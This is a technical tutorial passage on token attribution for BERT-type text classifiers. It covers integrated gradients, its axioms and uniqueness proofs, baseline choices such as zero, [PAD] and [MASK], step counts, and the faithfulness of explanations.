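# Input attribution for text classifiers: integrated gradients, DecompX, and where they fail

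## What a token attribution says about a text classifier

Input attribution is a way to explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input a number, called an attribution score, for how much that part moved the model towards or away from its output. A text classifier assigns texts labels from a fixed list, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, and the parts of its input are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map, with one colour for tokens that count towards the label and another for those that count against it.

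Much of the research on text classifiers concerns BERT, a neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2018, and its close relatives. These models are much smaller than today's large language models but are still in use. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks. After training on each task, the BERT-type models classified about as well as the large ones, and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Both large models have since been succeeded by newer ones, so the accuracy result may not hold for the newest models, but the cost gap seems more likely to last. Anyone who runs a BERT-type classifier also has access to its weights and every intermediate number it computes. Integrated gradients (2017) and DecompX (2023), two methods for computing token scores,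 both need that access.

### From a review to a logit

Before a BERT classifier processes the film review "Slow but deeply moving.", software splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole, but a rarer word may be split into several pieces. The software also adds a [CLS] token at the start and a separator at the end, which makes seven tokens, including the full stop. Each token then gets an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built this embedding by adding three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for which of two sentences it belongs to (a single review needs only one of the two sentence vectors).

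The seven vectors pass through twelve layers in the smaller of the two original models. Each layer takes in seven vectors and puts out seven new ones. Its first component is attention, the only place where information moves from one token to another. For each token i the network computes a weight αᵢⱼ on every token j, with the weights for one i adding up to 1, and forms

zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ W + b

Here xⱼ is the vector of token j, W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a learned constant vector, the bias. The compact notation follows Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*. A layer has twelve of these attention heads, each with its own α and W, and adds up their results. The network then adds the token's old vector xᵢ to zᵢ (the residual connection) and passes the sum through layer normalisation:

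LN(z) = γ ⊙ (z − m) / s + β

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 768 entries of z, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and γ and β are learned vectors. This keeps the numbers in a steady range from layer to layer.

Next comes a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately:

FFN(z) = f(z W₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

The first matrix widens the vector to 3,072 entries and the second brings it back to 768. The activation function f is applied between them. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps most negative ones close to zero. The layer ends with another residual connection and another normalisation.

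After the twelfth layer the classifier uses only the final vector of the [CLS] token. The classification head, a small network of two layers, turns it into logits:

y = u(x_CLS W_pool + b_pool) W_cls + b_cls

with u a second activation function. The result y holds one logit, or raw score, for each label. If the logits are 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", the softmax function (exponentiate, then scale so that the results add up to 1) gives "positive" a probability of about 95%.

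All these weights come from two rounds of training. Devlin and colleagues first trained the network to predict selected words in books and Wikipedia articles, after replacing most of those words with a mask token. Fine-tuning then adds the last layer of the head and adjusts every weight using labelled examples.

If the network only multiplied by fixed matrices and added, anyone could trace "slow" through it and calculate its part of the logit. Several steps prevent this. The network computes the weights α from the tokens themselves, so "but" can change how much of "slow" reaches the [CLS] vector. Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the tokens. The activation function is nonlinear, so applying it to the sum of the tokens' contributions is not the same as applying it to each contribution and then adding. Attribution methods differ largely in how they handle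 these steps.

### Three readings of "why positive?"

For a given label, an attribution is a list of scores, one per token. A positive score means that the token counts for the label, and a negative score means that it counts against it. A classifier with three labels has three such lists for the same text. What it means for a token to "contribute" is less clear, because a person who asks why the review came out positive may want to know any of three things: how the logit would change if each token changed slightly; what each token adds compared with some other input, such as an empty review; or how the logit of 2 divides among the tokens.

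These requests can have opposite answers. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that doesn't involve a neural network. Let a person's capital in ten years be C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. An extra dollar adds $10 to the final capital if invested in x₂ and $1.05 if invested in x₁. Suppose the person has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂. Of the final $115,000, x₁ supplied $105,000 and x₂ supplied $10,000 (the paper misprints this last figure as 1,000). x₁ therefore ranks first by contribution to the total, although x₂ ranks first by the effect of an extra dollar, and both rankings are correct.

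Plain gradients measure how the logit responds to a small change in a token's embedding. They give the slope of the logit in each of the embedding's 768 directions, and these slopes are combined into one score for the token. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates the limitation with a picture of a car. The slopes explain what would make it more or less a car, but the user presumably wanted to know what makes it a car. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, found this problem in a photograph of a scooter. Patches of empty street received high scores because scooter-like shapes there would have raised the output, although the street was no evidence of a scooter. In text, a very small step away from the embedding of "slow" also generally leads to a point that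 is not the embedding of any word.

Integrated gradients is based on comparing the input with another input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that when people blame an event on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. An attribution method therefore needs a reference input, the baseline, to represent that absence. The paper also shows that the gradient alone can miss the difference. For example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so it attributes nothing to x, even though x is responsible for the whole rise from 0 to 1. A probability near 100% flattens out in much the same way. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, and its scores sum to the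 output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

Decomposition divides the output value among the inputs. Samek and colleagues point out that for a linear classifier with inputs xₚ and weights wₚ, the natural share of input p is xₚwₚ, while sensitivity depends only on wₚ. For deep networks, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards, layer by layer, splitting each neuron's score among the neurons that feed into it so that the total stays the same. DecompX works forwards, keeping a separate vector for each input token all the way to the classification head, and the resulting shares add up to the logit.

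Adding a constant to the investment example separates the last two readings. Suppose a bank adds a gift of 5,000 whatever the person invests, bringing the total to 120,000. The slopes stay the same. Compared with a person who invested nothing, the two investments still account for 105,000 and 10,000, and the gift drops out because both people receive it. But dividing the full 120,000 between the investments requires assigning the gift to them, and the model doesn't determine how. The biases in BERT raise the same problem. The comparison also has a weakness, because its result depends on the other person's investments. Against someone who also put 100,000 into x₁, that investment scores zero.

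*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that a list of scores cannot satisfy both completeness and the small-change reading, even in a weak form. Completeness means that the scores add up to the output, or to the output minus the output at the baseline. The two conflict because a linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters, its weights and its constant, and D scores cannot summarise them all. So a user has to choose a question before choosing a method. Ancona and colleagues think that an explanation should normally report the effect of a feature's presence, which seems right for someone who wants to know why a review came out positive. The slopes are a better guide for someone who wants to change the verdict with the least editing, though only an approximate one, since words do not change by small steps.

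### Attention weights and perturbation

Attention weights alone are not an attribution, though they can be mistaken for one because the network already computes them. A twelve-layer BERT produces 144 tables of them for every text. But α is only the share of a token's vector in the mixture, and Modarressi and colleagues object that it ignores the vector it multiplies. If W shrinks that vector almost to nothing, even a large weight has little effect. The weights also have no sign and are not tied to any label.

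Perturbation methods change the text, rerun the classifier and compare the outputs, without using the classifier's internals. Occlusion, the simplest, replaces one token at a time with a neutral stand-in and records how far the output falls. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the text with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the coefficients of a few words as their scores.

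SHAP scores each token using the Shapley value from game theory. It starts from a baseline, switches the tokens on one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the output. A token's score is its average change over all possible orders. Seven tokens have 5,040 orders, so practical versions approximate the average.

Occlusion and SHAP scores, like those from integrated gradients, are read as comparisons, but the methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the entire change in output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the straight path from baseline to input. The Shapley value credits half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

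### When the right explanation looks wrong

Suppose the training data included several hundred signed reviews by one critic, Penrose, nearly all of them favourable. A classifier could easily learn to associate the name with positive reviews. If the name supplied most of the positive logit for "Slow but deeply moving. Penrose", an accurate attribution would give "Penrose" the highest score and "moving" a fairly low one. A reader will suspect that the method is broken, because a signature is no reason to think a film good. A method that highlighted "deeply moving" instead would seem much more plausible but would misrepresent how the model classified the review.

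Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They warn against confusing the two, using the example of a judge who consults a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

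The Penrose classifier is made up, but Ribeiro and colleagues had a very similar real one. It sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Without the headers, the classifier relied on the names of prolific posters. The classifier was simpler than BERT and used only single words, but the misleading patterns were in the data, where any model could have learned them.

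Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that people can't test faithfulness by judging whether an explanation looks good, since they wouldn't need the explanation if they knew how the model worked. Nor do better decisions by users prove that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. This argument seems correct, but human expectations are still useful. "Posting" aroused suspicion only because people knew that the word had no bearing on religion. They could use that knowledge to learn something about the classifier, but only if the scores were faithful.

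Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that an explanation can be perfectly faithful. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so there will always be some input on which it fails. They would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs.

Developers are the most obvious users of token scores. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) lists debugging and finding spurious correlations among the scores' purposes, and Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, demonstrate their toolkit on a typical case, the misclassified line "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie". Ribeiro and colleagues add choosing between two models with similar accuracy and discovering leaked data, such as a patient number that happens to predict the diagnosis. Other people want scores to justify a decision.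 A doctor may ask what a recommendation rests on, and European law (the AI Act and the data protection regulation) pressures companies to be able to explain automated decisions. An unfaithful score wastes time in debugging, but in a justification it can mislead the person whom the decision affects, especially if it is plausible. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on explaining text models. Their main requirements were faithfulness and simplicity, and 73% of this small sample were not satisfied with the methods they had.

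## How integrated gradients computes token scores

The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is 0 and doesn't reflect the earlier rise. Averaged from x = 0 to x = 2, the gradient is 1/2, because it is 1 over the first half of that range and 0 over the second. Multiplying this average by the distance, 2, gives 1, the total change in output. Integrated gradients does the same calculation for every number in the input at once.

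### The path integral

Let F be the output to explain, x the input and x′ the baseline. For a text, x is one long list. The seven tokens of "Slow but deeply moving.", with 768 numbers each, make 5,376 coordinates, and i now numbers these coordinates instead of tokens. The path from x′ to x is a straight line, so at stage t (between 0 and 1) every coordinate has covered the same fraction t of its way. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of coordinate i as

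IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The integral is the average slope of the output in direction i along the line, and the factor in front of it is the distance coordinate i moved. Gradient×Input, an older method that needs less computation, multiplies the slope at the input by the input itself. It therefore uses only the slope at the last point of the line and measures the distance from zero.

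A computer has to make do with a limited number of points. With m evenly spaced steps, the integral becomes a Riemann sum:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

In the one-variable example, five steps put the points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the score is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 instead of 1. The score rises to about 0.95 with 21 steps and 0.99 with 101.

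The proof of completeness is short. Write g(t) = F(x′ + t(x − x′)) for the output at stage t. By the chain rule,

g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′))

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side turns each term into IGᵢ. Therefore

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

The same argument works for any smooth path from x′ to x, so completeness is no reason to prefer the straight one.

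It does need a condition on F. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that F be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, object that this is too weak, since Cantor's staircase function rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere. Their corrected version requires a limit on how steep F can be and a gradient at almost every point of the path. The function max(x₁, x₂) fails the second requirement on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the whole path lies on the crease where neither partial derivative exists. BERT's activation function is a smooth curve, so this is unlikely to be a problem when explaining a BERT classifier. For networks with creases, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved that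 the scores from increasingly close smooth approximations converge to the network's own scores, provided that the path doesn't run along a crease.

### The axioms and what they exclude

When an attribution method does badly in an experiment, the fault may lie with the method, the model, or the unnatural inputs the experiment created. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that separated these causes. So they listed properties an attribution method should have, which they called axioms, and looked for a method that had them.

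Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients and Gradient×Input both break this rule at x = 2 in the example above. Two methods from image recognition, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, also break it. Both discard negative signals during the backward pass. The second part, also known as the dummy axiom, requires a score of zero for any feature that the output does not depend on. This rules out dividing the change in output equally among all the tokens, even though that would satisfy completeness.

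Implementation invariance requires identical scores for any two networks that give the same output for every input. With ReLU(z) standing for max(0, z), Sundararajan and colleagues compare

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The expressions inside the outer brackets differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0. At the input (3, 1), both output 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT, a method that replaces slopes with differences between each unit's value at the input and at the baseline, gives the same scores for f but gives 2 and −1 for g. LRP also gives the two networks different scores.

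This counts against DeepLIFT and LRP if the user wants to know how the output depends on the input, because the difference between f and g is then irrelevant. A user who wants to know how a particular network computed its output may well want to see that difference. Methods that split the output layer by layer, such as DecompX, depend on the network's internal computation by design.

Under linearity, if a classifier averages the outputs of two others, its token scores must be the average of theirs. Rescaling the scores so that the top token always gets 1 breaks this rule, and so does discarding their signs.

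Symmetry requires two variables to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the function's output and they equal each other in the input and in the baseline. For example, take F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). A path that raises x₁ to 1 and then raises x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, because the output stays at 0 until x₂ moves. The straight-line path gives each variable a score of 1/2.

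Integrated gradients and the Shapley-Shubik method, the calculation behind SHAP, both satisfy every axiom above, but they give different scores for min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). At a fraction t of the way along, the point is (t, 3t) and the minimum is t. The slope is 1 in the direction of x₁ and 0 in the direction of x₂ along the whole line, so the scores are 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 0 = 0. Shapley-Shubik changes the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders. If x₁ changes first, the output is still 0 at (1, 0) and rises to 1 when x₂ changes, so x₂ gets the credit. In the other order x₁ gets it, so each input scores 1/2 on average.

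Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ at (2, 2), again with a baseline of zero. Shapley-Shubik splits the output equally, while integrated gradients gives 100/101 of it to x₁, which they think is fairer because x₁ enters the product a hundred times. For the minimum of x₁ and x₂, however, a small change in the inputs can reverse the scores. Integrated gradients gives everything to x₁ at (1, 1.001) and everything to x₂ at (1.001, 1), although the output is 1 in both cases. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, proved that such jumps can occur in networks built with ReLU or max. They also derived a limit on how fast the scores can change when the gradient changes gradually.

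### The uniqueness claim and its repair

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrated gradients satisfies the axioms and is the only single-path method that does. They argued for this uniqueness in two steps, both of which have counterexamples. The first step was that only path methods, which add up gradients along some path from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness. The second was that among methods that use a single path, only the straight line preserves symmetry.

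The first step came from a theorem in economics by Eric Friedman about ways of sharing a project's cost among its users. Lundstrom and colleagues noticed that the theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that shares are never negative. A classifier's logit can fall as well as rise, so negative scores have to be allowed, which also allows paths that double back. Suppose the path for F = x₁x₂ goes once around the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The scores are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the other three axioms also hold. But x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers F on this square. No path without backtracking, and no average of such paths, would give x₁ a negative score here.

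Lerma and Lucas refuted the second step. The symmetry axiom restricts the path only when two inputs have equal values at both ends of the path. Otherwise, a method can follow a curved path and still satisfy the axiom as worded. They constructed such a method but called it artificial and saw no reason to give up the straight line for it.

The repair needed further axioms, and Lundstrom and colleagues added one called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative score if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. Only path methods without backtracking, and averages of them, satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom. Shapley-Shubik is one of those averages. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved that integrated gradients is the only method to satisfy certain larger sets of axioms.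 One of these sets also requires the scores to stay the same when an input changes units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This requirement forces the path to keep the same shape for every input and baseline, and symmetry then makes it straight.

That result covers only methods that use a single path without backtracking, but another covers all methods that use a baseline. It combines linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and the change of units with proportionality, which requires each input's score to be proportional to its value when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for investors sharing a return than for the inputs of a model. They also doubt that a single best attribution method exists, since no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property.

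The theorems offer limited support for using integrated gradients on text. Their axioms treat each coordinate as a separate feature, but readers care about words, and a single one of the 768 numbers in an embedding usually has no meaning that a person could interpret. The theorems do rule out some bad ways of dividing credit among the coordinates for a given baseline, but they don't help the user choose that baseline.

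### Choosing an output and running the calculation

F can be a label's logit or its probability. Suppose the review has logits of 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and the baseline has 0 for both. The token scores for the "positive" logit add up to 2. The probability of "positive" rises from 50% to about 95%, so the scores for the probability add up to about 0.45. The choice of F can also change how the tokens rank. A token that only lowers the "negative" logit gets a score of zero if F is the "positive" logit, but a score above zero if F is the probability, which depends on the gap between the two logits.

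Sundararajan and colleagues define the method for outputs between 0 and 1, such as probabilities. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested it on both probabilities and logits, with two baselines and either 100 or 1,000 steps, making eight versions in total. A table of scores is therefore hard to interpret without these settings.

Software then builds m blended versions of the text. In version k, each embedding lies k/m of the way from its baseline vector to its real one. The baseline is often a row of zero vectors or mask tokens, and the choice greatly affects the scores. The classifier processes the blends in batches, and one backward pass for each blend gives the slopes for all 5,376 coordinates. The software averages the slopes over the blends and multiplies each average by the coordinate's change from baseline to input. Any token that is the same in the baseline and the input gets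 a score of zero. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a translation system, they left the markers for the start and end of the sentence unchanged, so the whole change in output was divided among the words.

They also tried the method on a classifier that sorted questions by the type of answer expected. "How many" counted as evidence for a numeric answer, as one would expect. But in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no answer, a correlation the classifier's developers would presumably want to remove.

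### From 768 numbers to one score

The calculation gives each token 768 numbers, one per embedding coordinate, but a heat map shows one score per token. Either the sum of the numbers or their L2 norm, the length of the vector, can serve as that score. If embeddings had two coordinates and a token's numbers were (0.6, −0.5), the sum would be 0.1 and the norm would be √(0.36 + 0.25) ≈ 0.78. The positive sum shows that the token counted slightly for the label. The norm doesn't show this, because it would be the same for (−0.6, 0.5), which counts slightly against the label.

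If a second token has (0.3, 0.2) and no other tokens differ from the baseline, the output changes by 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6. The two tokens' sums are 0.1 and 0.5, which add up to 0.6, so summing preserves completeness. Their norms are 0.78 and 0.36, which add up to 1.14, and this total doesn't correspond to anything in the model. The norms also reverse the ranking, placing the first token above the second.

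The sum of the products across an embedding's coordinates measures what their joint movement along the path added to the output. The norm registers effects that cancel in the sum, and a token with large opposing effects is perhaps not the same as one that does nothing. But the norm depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. If the average slopes are (1, 1) and the token moved by (1, −1), the products are 1 and −1, with a sum of 0 and a norm of 1.41. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the slopes become (1.41, 0) and the movement (0, −1.41), so both products and their norm are 0. The sum is still 0 because it is the dot product of the average gradient and the movement, which does not change when the axes rotate. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* defines integrated gradients for text as this dot product.

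When the tokenizer splits a word, the sums for its pieces can be added without changing the total attribution. Norms are never negative, so if they are added instead, each extra piece can only move the word up the ranking.

### Steps and the completeness check

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores to within 5% of the difference in output, F(x) − F(x′). Their translation system was more nonlinear and took 100 to 1,000 steps. They advise users to compare the sum with the actual difference and add steps if the two are too far apart.

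Later work suggests that the number of steps needed depends heavily on the model. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps on large language models. The gap between the total score and the output changed little beyond about 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, but it was more erratic for Qwen, so the paper used 1,000 steps for that model. *XU-RS* (2026), also on language models, used different numbers of steps within a single calculation: 512 for 123 reference inputs and 2,048 for the remaining five. This took 73,216 gradient evaluations, compared with 262,144 if every reference input had received 2,048. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather predictions, recommends only eight steps. In one hurricane forecast, four steps recovered 99.42% of the change in predicted temperature, though with so few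 steps the gap varied considerably from case to case.

Individual token scores can be wrong even when the gap is small. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap is exactly the numerical error in the total, so errors in individual scores can cancel. If too few steps make "slow" 0.3 too high and "moving" 0.3 too low, the total is still right. *GNN-VIEW* also computes the scores again with twice as many steps and correlates the two sets, which can catch such errors. Neither check can detect a bad baseline, because the scores add up whatever the baseline is. A percentage gap is also useless when the input and the baseline have nearly the same output, because the divisor is then close to zero.

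Few studies report how much extra steps help in practice. Tuck and Verma (2025) did so in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* while building a detector for adversarial texts, in which an attacker has swapped words until the classifier makes a mistake. The detector ranks the words of a text by importance, masks the top 20 one at a time, and records how far the model's internal representation of the text shifts each time. A small network then uses the importance scores and the shifts to predict whether someone has tampered with the text. They compared four step counts for ranking words by integrated gradients in one setting, a RoBERTa classifier (a close relative of BERT) on the news-topic dataset AG News, attacked with TextFooler. In the table, F1 combines the detector's precision and recall, and nDCG measures how near the top of the ranking the swapped words appear.

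| Steps | Detector F1 | nDCG | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.803 | 0.640 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.813 | 0.644 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.824 | 0.645 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.839 | 0.645 | 0.30 |

The ranking of the swapped words hardly improved after 25 steps, but F1 kept rising. This may be because the detector uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The rise in F1 came from recall, which went from 0.82 to 0.92 while precision fell slightly. Accuracy rose only from 0.798 to 0.823 on a test set of 1,000 texts, where chance could account for about one percentage point. So 25 steps may be enough to pick out the most important words in a short text. However, this result comes from a single model, dataset and attack, and the swapped words are not necessarily the ones the classifier relied on.

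The plain gradient did better than integrated gradients on the same model, data and attack. Tuck and Verma scored each word by the L2 norm of its gradient, which takes a single backward pass, and the detector reached an accuracy of 0.887, against 0.823 for integrated gradients with 100 steps. This is probably because an attacker looks for words where a small change will overturn the prediction, and the gradient at the input measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in each word.

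## How the baseline and the path change the scores

Let F = x₁·x₂ and let the input be (2, 1), where the output is 2. With a baseline of (0, 0), the straight path runs through the points (2t, t) as t goes from 0 to 1. The slope of F with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 1/2 along the path, and x₁ changes by 2, so its score is 1. The slope with respect to x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, and x₂ changes by 1, so its score is also 1.

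With a baseline of (1, 0), the path runs through (1 + t, t). The slope for x₁ still averages 1/2, but x₁ now changes by only 1, so it scores 0.5. The slope for x₂ averages 1.5, so x₂ scores 1.5. Both pairs of scores correctly add up to 2, because F is 0 at both baselines.

Both pairs of scores are correct, but they answer different questions. Starting from (0, 0) shows what the two inputs contribute when neither is present at first. Starting from (1, 0) takes one unit of x₁ for granted and explains the rest. Scores therefore mean little without their baseline. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, compare this to the speed of a car, which is meaningless without a reference, usually the road. They complain that most explanation methods leave the reference unstated. For text, the baseline is also hard to choose, because no vector obviously represents the absence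 of a word.

### Neutral outputs

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the output at the baseline is close to zero. A user can then read the scores as shares of the output and ignore the baseline. If a classifier with two labels outputs a probability, the output at the baseline should instead be close to the neutral value of 50%, because a probability near zero for "positive" means near certainty for "negative".

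Suppose a classifier gives a blank review a 90% probability of being positive and the actual review 95%. With the blank review as the baseline, the token scores add up to 0.05, which leaves the other 90 percentage points unexplained. Models can produce predictions from blank inputs. When Cui and Fan gave an all-black picture to DETR, a model that finds objects in images, it still returned boxes and class scores. They recommend treating the model's output at the baseline as the zero point for its other outputs. This is sensible, and it means the scores explain F(x) − F(x′), not F(x) alone.

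A baseline can have a neutral output and still be a poor choice. The product x₁·x₂ is 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), but from (2, 0) all the credit goes to x₂. In a worse case, someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that a classifier scores it exactly zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, the attribution scores would partly reflect its contents. Sundararajan and colleagues, who describe this case, therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal, which is easy to picture for an image but much harder for a sentence.

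### The zero vector

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a zero vector for each token as the baseline for text. The paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so the zero vector represents the limit of unimportance. It acknowledges that the zero vector, unlike a black image, is not a valid input, since no token has it as its embedding.

The argument about norms is weaker than it sounds. Sundararajan and colleagues give no measurements for it, and the text models in their paper were a convolutional classifier and an older, recurrent translation system. In BERT, a word's vector is only one of three that are added to make the embedding, and layer normalisation rescales the sum before the first layer. The effect of a short word vector therefore depends on the lengths of the other two. Factors other than importance could also affect a word's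 norm, such as its frequency in the training data, and "not" is both common and important.

A zero baseline makes a word's score depend on the length of its vector. The score is w·ḡ, where w is the word's vector and ḡ is the average gradient along the path, so it can't be larger than the norm of w times the norm of ḡ. If "not" happened to have a short vector, it would need an unusually large average gradient to get a high score.

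An embedding set to zero doesn't stay zero inside the network, because biases and attention make it nonzero at the first layer. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) explains classifiers by multiplying each embedding by a mask value, where 0 represents a missing token. The method has to apply the mask again to the transformer's output if the classifier averages the final vectors of all tokens, but not if it uses only the [CLS] vector.

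Measuring the model's output directly gives better support for the zero vector. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) does this for BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that rates how much a text expresses agency, the drive to set and reach goals. Its ratings can be positive or negative, so an output of 0 is neutral. The paper compares baselines made of zeros, [PAD] tokens, [MASK] tokens and the mean of all RoBERTa's embeddings. Zeros gave the output nearest to 0 at every text length except about 10 to 20 tokens, where [PAD] and the mean were closer.

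### [PAD], [MASK] and a model trained on its baseline

Software adds [PAD] tokens to make the texts in a batch the same length, so [PAD] seems a natural way to represent the absence of content. *BiPETE* (2025), a transformer that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from codes in health records, uses a sequence of padding tokens as its uninformative baseline.

During training, the software normally blocks attention to padding, so no other token's vector depends on the [PAD] vector. Integrated gradients with a [PAD] baseline replaces the words with [PAD] and lets the network attend to it, which the network wasn't trained to do. In BERTAgent, the output for an all-[PAD] text peaked at very short lengths and settled at a high value for long ones.

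[MASK] should be more familiar to the classifier, since BERT's pretraining replaced some words with it. But pretraining masked only a minority of the words in a passage, and fine-tuning normally masks none, so a review made up entirely of [MASK] tokens is new to the classifier. BERT also learned to treat [MASK] as a word to be predicted from its neighbours, rather than as an absent word. In "Slow but deeply [MASK].", the neighbours suggest an approving adjective, and the network's representation of [MASK] may include some of that approval.

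Training can remove part of this mismatch. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. Its training masks each block of text at its own random rate between 0 and 100%. Madsen and colleagues use [MASK] as the baseline for integrated gradients because this training teaches the model that [MASK] means "no information at this position". They contrast it with zero vectors and padding, which ordinary language models never learn to treat as missing information.

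They also claim that the model was trained on every state along the path from [MASK] to the real token, but their own training procedure covers only the two ends. During training, each position holds either a real token or [MASK], never a vector 30% of the way between them.

Madsen and colleagues define a token's attribution as the fall in the logit when [MASK] replaces that token alone, but they compute integrated gradients, which can give a different number. In the product example with zero as the absent value, removing either input lowers the output by 2, while integrated gradients gives each input a score of 1.

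Steerling-8B is not a classifier, but the same idea applies to classifiers. Someone fine-tuning BERT could mask random tokens in the labelled examples, so that partly masked reviews become ordinary inputs. Madsen and colleagues say a 2024 method does this during fine-tuning. It requires control over the training and changes the classifier, so it doesn't help explain one that is already in use.

### Averages over several baselines

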